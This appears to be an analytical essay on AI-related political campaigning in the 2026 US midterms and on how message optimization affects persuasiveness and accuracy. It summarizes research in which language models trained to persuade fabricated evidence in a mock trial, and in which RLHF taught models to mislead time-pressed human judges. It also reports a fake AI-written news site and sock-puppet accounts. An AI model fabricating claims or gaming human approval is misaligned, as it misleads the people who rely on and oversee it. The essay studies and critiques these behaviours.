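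### Campaign advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both messages.

Public First Action's super PACs did the same in Texas, where their advertisements for a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, took opposite sides on President Trump. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that advertisements from both networks often left it out.

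The claims about McAdams and Gober concern different men and could both be true, and both networks have said openly that they support candidates in either party. Bellingcat's headline is therefore a little unfair in calling this world "contradictory". But voters can't learn from these advertisements why the sponsor cares about the race. A Utah Democrat who wanted strict AI rules might have come to like McAdams without knowing that the money came from people who oppose such rules.

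By late February 2026, American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf in the primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The newspaper noted that most voters are skeptical of AI and do not want data centers nearby, which gives an industry group good reason to campaign on other issues.

That explanation fits Leading the Future better than Public First Action, whose call for safeguards is popular. A simpler explanation, which fits both, is that a message about Trump may well win more votes in a partisan race than any message about AI. A sponsor who discovers this learns only about voters. These advertisements make no argument about AI, so readers have no such argument to discount.

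### Influencers and a purchased following

Build American AI does argue about AI, and China is one of its main themes. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's messages. Lorenz learned of the campaign when an agency tried to recruit her, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by framing China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The suggested themes included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

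AI safety groups pay creators too, as ControlAI did with SciShow. In both cases, the important thing for viewers is whether the video names the sponsor, because they can't take into account a payment they don't know about. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) refers to undisclosed payments to influencers as part of the industry's campaign.

Build American AI also used advertisements to recruit supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on these advertisements, then described more than 500,000 people on its mailing list as "grassroots" advocates. The advertisements cost little more than a dollar per person recruited and drew 10 to 12 million views, or at least 20 for each person who signed up. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had grown to nearly a million.

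*Astroturfing* means presenting a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary citizens. The people on the list appear to be real, but it is less clear what they agreed to. Some advertisements asked them to help the American AI industry "beat China". Another read "Congress must act now", and a third asked for support for Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted strict federal regulation could have signed up after seeing either of the last two. Yet the letter the group provides for supporters to send asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

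Build American AI's list would probably look much the same whether or not many Americans wanted light regulation, so it is poor evidence that they do. It can still be useful for lobbying legislators. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. The group graded candidates and sent supporters to the Capitol, which made a few executives' demands look like the wishes of a "crypto voter". Brad Carson of Public First Action called Build American AI's list "vaporware". Transformer also noted that his own group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although Anthropic was then its only disclosed donor.

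Some of the industry's online activity was fabricated. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone attacked property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and people associated with the super PAC blamed inflammatory language from AI's critics. Build American AI then admitted that an outside vendor had run several such accounts.

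A reader who came across John Doomer's posts would have taken them as evidence that some AI safety supporters talk about violence. The vendor could have written the posts even if no supporter had ever talked about violence, so they were not evidence about the movement. The vendor's work is also no reason to doubt genuine threats from other people.

### How firm is the link between OpenAI and Acutus?

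The news site The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. In April 2026 a reporter who called himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Calvin was suspicious and passed the email on. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen did not exist and that AI had written nearly the whole site.

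Johnston has strong evidence for this. An AI detector flagged 69 percent of the articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found the site's editing tools in code the site sent to every visitor's browser. They included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. In the site's records of its editorial reviews, the median time between resolving the first problem in an article and resolving the last was 44 seconds.

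The evidence about who ran the site is circumstantial. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of them. Several articles favored industries that Novus represents, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, which Brockman funds. Johnston inferred from this that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be paying for Acutus.

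This chain depends on three claims that Johnston could not document: that Novus ran the site, that Targeted Victory commissioned its AI articles, and that it did so for Leading the Future. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun". If a reader finds each claim 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 51 percent likely. Only around 15 percent of the site's articles were about AI, and many of the others served unrelated interests such as drug makers and Republican Senate campaigns.

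Leading the Future replied that a third-party vendor appeared to have used Acutus "without our knowledge" and that it had dropped the vendor. So a firm that worked for the super PAC apparently did use Acutus, but it is not known whether anyone at the super PAC asked for the articles. The link to OpenAI is weaker, since it depends on Brockman's personal donations and on Lehane's advice when the super PAC was starting up. Nobody has produced evidence of a payment or an instruction from the company.

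The claim became stronger as others repeated it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, had itself received an email from "Michael Chen". It wrote in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". Johnston had traced possible funding, and nothing he found shows that OpenAI owned the site. He is not a neutral observer, since he investigates AI companies for a living and says an anonymous account from the same political network had targeted him. But most of what he found was in public code that others could check. According to Plagiarism Today, the site attracted almost no readers and stopped publishing after it was exposed.

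### Company advertising and private research

AI companies also advertise in their own names. OpenAI and Anthropic both bought Super Bowl commercials in February 2026. Such commercials promote products and don't mention regulation, though they may still affect how viewers feel about AI. Viewers at least know which company paid for the commercial and what it wants from them.

Executives also openly discuss how the industry should talk. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported that Lehane was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them faced personal attacks. Lehane had good reasons to ask for this however dangerous AI is, because calmer language might protect executives and would suit a company that wants the public to worry less.

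Companies and their political allies have little reason to publish research on which messages work. Publishing a successful message would mostly help a company's opponents, and publishing the failures would be embarrassing. Safety groups, by contrast, share their results so that other small campaigns can use them. Engagious apparently wrote the pro-industry script in its tests itself.

Online advertising also lets campaigns test messages without a survey. When Build American AI runs one advertisement about beating China and another about a national standard, it can see which brings in more sign-ups per dollar and put its money into that one. Outsiders can see both advertisements in Google's or Meta's archive, but not the number of sign-ups.

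*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages and reported how each one scored, so readers can consult those results when deciding how much to discount an argument from the safety side. For an industry argument, they have to guess how much testing was done. Build American AI, for example, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in a few months, so it could certainly afford to test its messages, but no public record shows whether it did or how much.

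### The Bores primary and the November results

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept. Of this, $21.3 million went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates, Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him.

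The side that supported Bores spent nearly twice as much AI money as the side that opposed him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for him and more than $8.1 million against him, somewhat more in total than Sledge's figure. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Transformer reported that Leading the Future had by then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against Bores, who sponsored it. Bores told The Intercept that he thought all this money had made AI a more prominent issue.

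By July, Leading the Future had an impressive record elsewhere. CNBC counted 28 candidates it had backed, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Such a record depends heavily on which races a group enters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. A newsletter credited Fairshake with winning about 92 percent of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's overall win rate is therefore selected evidence, much like the message that scores best in a campaign's tests.

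AI super PACs mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have preferred to earn the goodwill of candidates who were going to win anyway. Either motive would lead to the same spending, so we can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

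Of the competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

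These results can't show whether the advertisements worked. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or the money might have helped Andrews by giving her something to attack. It was also a bad year for Republicans. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those Public First backed, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

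Those with a stake in the outcome sounded more certain. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

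## What does optimizing a message do to its persuasiveness and its accuracy?

A randomized trial can show whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind, which election results can't. A campaign that hires a testing company such as Swayable uploads several draft advertisements, and Swayable shows each one to a different group of people. Another group watches something unrelated, such as a warning about texting while driving. Everyone then says how likely they are to vote for the candidate. An advertisement's effect is the difference between the answers of the group that saw it and those of the group that saw the warning.

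How far people should lower their trust in a tested message depends partly on how testing affects its persuasiveness and accuracy. If testing makes a message much more persuasive without improving its evidence, people who treat it like any other message will change their minds too much.

### How much campaigns gain from testing

Campaigns rarely publish their experiments, and those they do publish may be the ones with flattering results. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by analyzing Swayable's complete archive of tests of candidate videos from the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The archive held 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with about half a million respondents.

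In 2018 the average advertisement moved people 2.3 points toward its candidate on a 100-point scale. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviation of these effects, roughly their typical distance from the average, was about half the average effect, so advertisements that work 50 percent better or worse than average are common.

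Suppose that effects follow a bell curve with this spread and that a campaign makes five advertisements. If its test always identified the best one, that advertisement would on average be about 58 percent more persuasive than a typical one. With twenty advertisements, the advantage would rise only to about 93 percent. Real tests do worse because luck usually accounts for part of the winner's score. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead in the test will disappear when the campaign runs the advertisement.

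Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with and without message testing. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, that each test respondent costs $2.50, and that $200 of untested advertising wins one vote. Testing would add about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 that a $1 million campaign would win without it, and about 15,200 to the 25,000 that a $5 million campaign would win. The richer campaign gains more because it can test more advertisements and then show the best one to more people. By the same logic, Build American AI could gain far more from testing than the tiny Campaign for AI Safety.

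These are large percentages of a small effect. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an advertisement's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in the field. An advertisement that moves survey answers by 1.5 points would move the real vote by about 0.015 points, or one or two votes for every 10,000 viewers. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck state their finding in the title of their 2020 paper, *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of voters.

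Nobody seems to have a reliable way to make an advertisement more persuasive either. Research assistants coded Swayable's videos for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as negativity, anger, testimonials and new facts about the candidate. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent result across elections. Pushier advertisements made people view the candidate more favorably, but not more likely to vote for them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reached a similar conclusion from 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to tell a story. So a ranking of AI messages from October 2025 may already be out of date, and a critic can't assume that an advertisement is unusually persuasive because its tone is frightening.

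Four of the Swayable paper's eight authors have a financial interest in the company, and the paper's conclusion that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budgets on testing is good for its business. However, the data are public, so readers can check the results. Recalculation from those data led to a handful of small corrections (the 2018 standard deviation was 1.4 points, not 1.5) but did not change the conclusions. A bigger problem for readers interested in AI is that the archive covers only videos that favored Democrats, and none about issues.

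### Asking people which message persuades them

Swayable measures what people think of a candidate after they watch an ad. Many tests of AI messages instead measure what people think of the message itself, which is cheaper and easier.

The MaxDiff survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and Engagious's dial tests collected ratings of this kind. Social Change Lab's trial measured two outcomes, willingness to act and petition signatures. The test of vivid stories on the Effective Altruism Forum and the FrameWorks Institute's experiments also measured outcomes.

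Some ratings of a message look like measurements of its effect. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent said they became more concerned. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand. He instead asked them afterward whether the reading had changed it, and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned." Twenty of the participants were friends and relatives. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest, though chance could easily explain the differences between the four texts.

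In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had recorded both how persuasive people rated each message and how much it actually persuaded. The message rated more persuasive was the one that persuaded more in only 58 percent of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

In a 2007 review of 40 cases, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes (1 would be a perfect match). They concluded that ratings are valuable for planning a campaign. O'Keefe objects that this correlation compares people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. A smoker who already plans to quit will tend to praise every antismoking advertisement and then quit, while a committed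 smoker will scorn them all and keep smoking. Ratings and behavior would then match from person to person even if no advertisement had any effect. Similarly, someone who already fears AI may give high marks to any warning about it.

Attitudes and intentions are a much better guide than ratings to which message will change behavior. O'Keefe's later paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, found across 317 studies that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. So Social Change Lab had good reason to rank its themes by willingness to act.

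If ratings identify the more persuasive message little better than chance, a campaign that uses MaxDiff or dial testing may choose messages its audience likes but gain hardly any persuasive power. Critics who call such messages "optimized" may overestimate how much the tests improve them.

### A survey before and after a talk

Even a measured change in belief can be hard to interpret. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after.

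Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. These 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

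The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this upward shift, based entirely on the split of 29 to 6. That split is 3,734 times as probable if everyone who changes has a 29-in-35 chance of moving up as it is if the chances are even. Kestin and Soares took the 29 in 35 from the result itself, which gives the largest ratio that any assumed chance of moving up could produce. The ratio therefore overstates the evidence, but luck is still a very poor explanation for the shift.

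There was no control group, so ruling out luck doesn't show that the arguments caused the shift. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, or because an hour in a room full of worried people affected them. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, those who remained would look more persuadable than the whole audience was. The organizers could have asked a random half of the audience to take the second survey just before the talk, then compared the two halves. The survey shows that beliefs rose during the event but gives only a rough idea of how much the arguments contributed, and Soares had a stake in the result.

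The changes varied with how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but an argument probably has less effect on people who have heard it before and can judge it for themselves.

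### What happens to accuracy when chatbots try harder

To study how optimization affects accuracy, researchers can vary how strongly they optimize a chatbot to persuade, which they can't easily do with a human campaign, and they can check every claim it makes. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

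Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a month later 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, remained. The researchers also had some people read a 200-word message from a model instead, which moved opinion by about 7 points, as calculated from their figures. That is several times the effect of a candidate advertisement in Swayable's surveys. Opinions about policies may be easier to change than opinions about candidates, and if so, messages about AI policy could change opinion more than the advertising research suggests.

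One of the methods closely resembles message testing. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Another method trained chatbots to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. The table shows how these and two other changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points.

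| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to make facts up (Llama 405B) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Choosing replies for their predicted effect lowered accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the older and newer versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had not published how it trained either one, so we can't attribute that drop to a deliberate effort to persuade. Having the chatbots imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but hardly more persuasive.

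The number of facts explains much of this pattern. Telling the chatbot to supply lots of facts and evidence persuaded people most. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Under it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. That works out to at least 15 accurate claims per conversation instead of fewer than 8, but also 9 or more inaccurate ones instead of about 2.

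The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and across all the experiments inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. According to a comment at Science Media Centre Spain, the paper does not claim that inaccurate information is more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

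Tailoring arguments to the individual increased their persuasiveness by only 0.4 points on average, and never by as much as 1 point. This is some reassurance to those who, like Weiss-Blatt, worry about campaigns that tailor their wording to each audience, though tailoring to a party might work differently from tailoring to a person.

In a related experiment, published in *Nature* at the same time as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the effects were strongest on people who had opposed the candidate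 and in conversations about policy rather than personality.

The researchers had told these chatbots to be truthful, but some of their claims were inaccurate, and the inaccuracies were uneven. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, attribute this to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two persuaders can evidently have the same instructions and aim and still differ in accuracy. The same may be true of campaigns about AI risk, so showing that two campaigns test their messages equally heavily does not show that they are equally unreliable.

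### Training on persuasion alone

Accuracy falls much further when a model is rewarded for persuading and not penalized for lying. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor, who was supposed to use only the evidence on record, and another played a juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three rounds.

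Before training, one small model could raise a stubborn juror's belief from 10 percent to about 59 percent. After 100 training steps, it could raise it to about 96 percent, but its fabricated claims had also increased from about one per trial to more than six. The paper gives an example from the trial of Francis Smith, who was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804 amid rumors of a ghost. The record includes the rumors and a warning to Millwood about his white clothing, but the claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing was invented.

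The habit carried over to games the model had not trained on, in which it sold houses or gave nutrition advice. It was also worse with a stubborn juror than with a neutral one. Honest methods worked too, since logical arguments were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish honest methods from invention. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasiveness and honesty when they told the model which methods were acceptable, trained it on a few honest examples and penalized dishonest methods. A campaign can do something similar by discarding inaccurate drafts before it tests the rest.

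Some of the fabrication seems to have been error rather than deceit. The researchers asked a model whether claims it had fabricated were true. Versions with more training were more likely to accept them, especially when asked while prosecuting the case. The experiment doesn't show that something similar happens to human campaigners, but if it does, asking whether they are sincere will reveal little about their accuracy. The juror was also a machine, and fabrications that persuade a machine may not persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no benefit from fabrication with human listeners.

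An older experiment did use human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to give answers that the judges would approve. The judges had only a few minutes to check answers about long texts or computer programs. Training led the judges to approve more wrong answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. Training for approval was enough to cause this, even though the models had no political case to make.

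Optimizing a message doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten disputed questions, including whether AI benefits society. They started with a small model trained on conspiracy websites, which made it comply with their instructions. Training it on persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain. Training it further on pairs of arguments, to favor the more persuasive one in each pair, added no measurable gain. Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse, with no clear gain from imitation and a real one from choosing between candidate replies. The models and methods differ too much to tell why the results disagree, but a campaign can't assume that another round of optimization will help.

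### Why accuracy falls in some cases and not in others

Accuracy depends first on what the persuader can change. When the FrameWorks Institute tested five definitions of AI, it chose among descriptions it had already written, each of which people could inspect. The chatbots wrote new claims during their conversations, so pressure to persuade could affect the accuracy of those claims. A campaign has little opportunity to become less accurate if it tests only the words "layoffs" and "labor displacement", and more if it searches for new facts.

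The audience's ability to check claims matters just as much. Wen and colleagues' judges were short of time, and a model could exploit their mistakes. People deciding whether to click on a video are in a similar position, and Spartz's retitled video took advantage of that. Engagious also optimized its message when it switched to the Hugging Face break-in, but the new message had to satisfy people who asked for proof.

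Making arguments more persuasive can also help people judge accurately when an opponent argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge had not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Judges picked the right answer more often after a debate than without one, and more often still when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. Presumably, a skilled debater with the right answer could find real quotations to support it and expose the weaknesses of the other side.

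That result requires two sides to answer each other on the same question in front of the same audience, which rarely happens in AI campaigns. Advertisements from Leading the Future and Public First often don't mention AI, and people who watch a sponsored video about extinction usually don't hear a reply. The debate at Harvard came closer, but Kestin was raising other people's objections as a moderator, and nobody had chosen or rehearsed them to win.

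### How human campaigns differ

There are two reasons to expect optimization to reduce accuracy less in advertisements than in chatbot conversations. First, a campaign writes an advertisement once, and its staff, lawyers and opponents can check every line, while a chatbot may make 25 claims in nine minutes that nobody but the user will ever read. Second, choosing one message out of 18 is a much weaker form of optimization than repeatedly rewarding a model for each rise in a juror's belief.

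The main way chatbots became inaccurate may not apply to human campaigners. Chatbots became more persuasive by presenting many facts, but not all of those facts were accurate. Among Swayable's advertisements, new facts did not reliably increase persuasiveness. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher considers it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not people, more persuasive. If advertisers gain little from adding more facts, they have less reason to invent them.

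However, the chatbot experiments count false statements, and a campaign can mislead without making any. Suppose a safety group has a list of twenty true facts about AI and advertises the three most alarming, while a company advertises the three most reassuring from the same list. A fact-checker would rate both advertisements accurate, but someone who saw only one would get a distorted idea of the other seventeen facts.

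## Why should an argument's source matter if the argument can be examined?

When an advertisement states three facts, a reader who doubts them can look them up. After that, the reader no longer seems to need to know who the sponsor is, because the facts would be the same whoever had picked them.

Rejecting the facts because of their sponsor would be the genetic fallacy. Engagious had a tactical reason to mention the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in would have been just as serious without the firm's focus groups. A speaker's bias doesn't make the reasoning bad either. *One-Sided Arguments* (Walton, 1999), a philosopher's manual on evaluating bias, starts from the premise that bias isn't always wrong. A defense lawyer's job is to argue one side, and jurors who stopped listening for that reason would miss the defense's arguments.

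The objection rests on an idea from probability called *screening off*. One piece of information screens off another when learning the first makes the second irrelevant. Suppose a stranger says that 391 is not prime. You would probably believe him if he were a mathematics professor, but you might not if he were drunk. Then he adds that 391 is 17 times 23. Once you have done the multiplication, it no longer matters whether he is a professor or a drunk. In symbols, P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument).

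But someone who already knew that the stranger was a professor would still learn something from hearing the two factors. So a person with an hour to spend on an argument about AI will usually learn more by reading it than by looking up who paid for it.

### What examination misses

Few arguments about AI are as easy to check as a multiplication. A reader can follow the reasoning in a report on AI and biological weapons but can't repeat the laboratory work. Suppose the argument needs five premises and the reader verifies three. If the source gets 95 percent of such premises right, the other two will both be right about 90 percent of the time. If it gets 70 percent right, this falls to 49 percent. The source matters less with each premise the reader checks, and would stop mattering in this respect if the reader checked all five.

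A reader can check every premise of an argument and still not know what the author left out. This doesn't matter for a proof that 391 isn't prime, because once the reader has confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391, no other fact could make it prime. Evidence about AI risk is never so conclusive, and a missing fact can outweigh the ones on the page. A reader could verify every word of an account of the Hugging Face break-in without learning that, according to METR, the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. To judge what might be missing, the reader has to know something about the source, in particular how the author chose what to include.

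### Ten studies, three of them in the advertisement

The *Filtered Evidence* entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Such evidence can be entirely true.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrated the problem with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had planned to report those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, making them 8 to 1. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favors tails. If he had decided to speak only when the probability that the coin favors heads was above 98 percent,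 then it is above 98 percent. The same true report can therefore justify a belief of 89 percent, 6 percent or more than 98 percent that the coin favors heads. Yudkowsky is an interested party in the debate about AI, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

The same reasoning applies to an advertisement. Suppose ten studies have looked at whether a chatbot harms teenagers. Each study has a 60 percent chance of reporting harm if the chatbot is harmful and a 40 percent chance if it is not. A reader who initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the chatbot is harmful sees an advertisement that cites three of the studies, all of which report harm. The table shows what the reader should conclude under three assumptions about how the advocate chose the studies.

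| How the advocate chose | Chance of this advertisement if harmful | Chance if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Belief in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three studies at random | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.38 | 77% |
| Had room for three and looked for three that report harm | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Cited every study that reports harm | 4.2% | 21.5% | 0.20 | 16.5% |

If the three studies were chosen at random, each multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, and together they multiply them by 3.38. An advocate who looks for three alarming studies among ten will usually find them even if the chatbot is harmless, so finding them proves little. If the advocate cites every study that helps, readers can infer that the other seven found no harm, and those seven outweigh the three.

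In the tutor example at the start, we assumed how often a group would turn up an alarming study. Here that chance follows from the number of studies available. If the advocate had five to choose from, the reader who saw three should end at 68 percent instead of 54. With twenty, the reader should stay almost exactly at 50.

Readers seldom know which rule an advocate followed. A reader might think it equally likely that the advocate had room for only three studies or cited everything useful. That reader would end at just under 50 percent, so three true and relevant studies would have no effect, even though the reader had verified each of them.

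In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky described how belief should change as an advocate talks. It should rise a little with each point, because each one rules out the possibility that the advocate had nothing more to say, and then drop sharply when the advocate says "Therefore" and stops. If an advocate is listing every study that reports harm, the reader's belief should be at 54 percent after the third study and fall to 16.5 percent when no fourth follows.

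A weak anecdote from a rich campaign can count against the campaign's claim, because listeners may assume the campaign would have used stronger evidence if it had any. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) presents a mathematical model in which a weak argument backfires only if the listener thinks the speaker is trying to persuade and prefers the strongest evidence available. The same argument from a neutral speaker should still slightly support its claim.

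The way an advocate presents a case can also indicate how strong the evidence is. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an advocate whose evidence was strong overall would add it up, so a list of separate items suggests an unimpressive total. By this reasoning, a group that tells one victim's story and gives no rate probably has no alarming rate to give. That inference is weaker if the group knows about the experiment on vivid stories, because it may then tell only the story even when it has an alarming rate.

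Yudkowsky also warned against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Someone annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject already, including the best evidence for the other side. A person who has read all ten studies doesn't have to guess what was left out, so neither the advertisement nor its sponsor should change that person's mind. Adjusting for selection is for newcomers who have heard only one side. Weiss-Blatt and Sacks have followed the AI debate for years, as have the campaigners they criticize, so none of them can dismiss an opponent's evidence just because someone selected it.

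### Can skepticism force an advocate to reveal everything?

Economists have studied how much an audience can learn from a speaker who can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman with a fixed number of pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom proved that when both act sensibly and anticipate each other, the buyer learns everything relevant that the salesman knows.

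The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never give a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than full disclosure would. Her opinion is therefore always at least as high as the data justify. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so she can't be too optimistic in some cases without being too pessimistic in others. She is never too pessimistic, so her opinion always matches what the data justify.

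The buyer achieves this by assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. Readers do the same when they conclude that the seven studies missing from the advertisement found no harm. The salesman gains nothing by hiding information from such a buyer.

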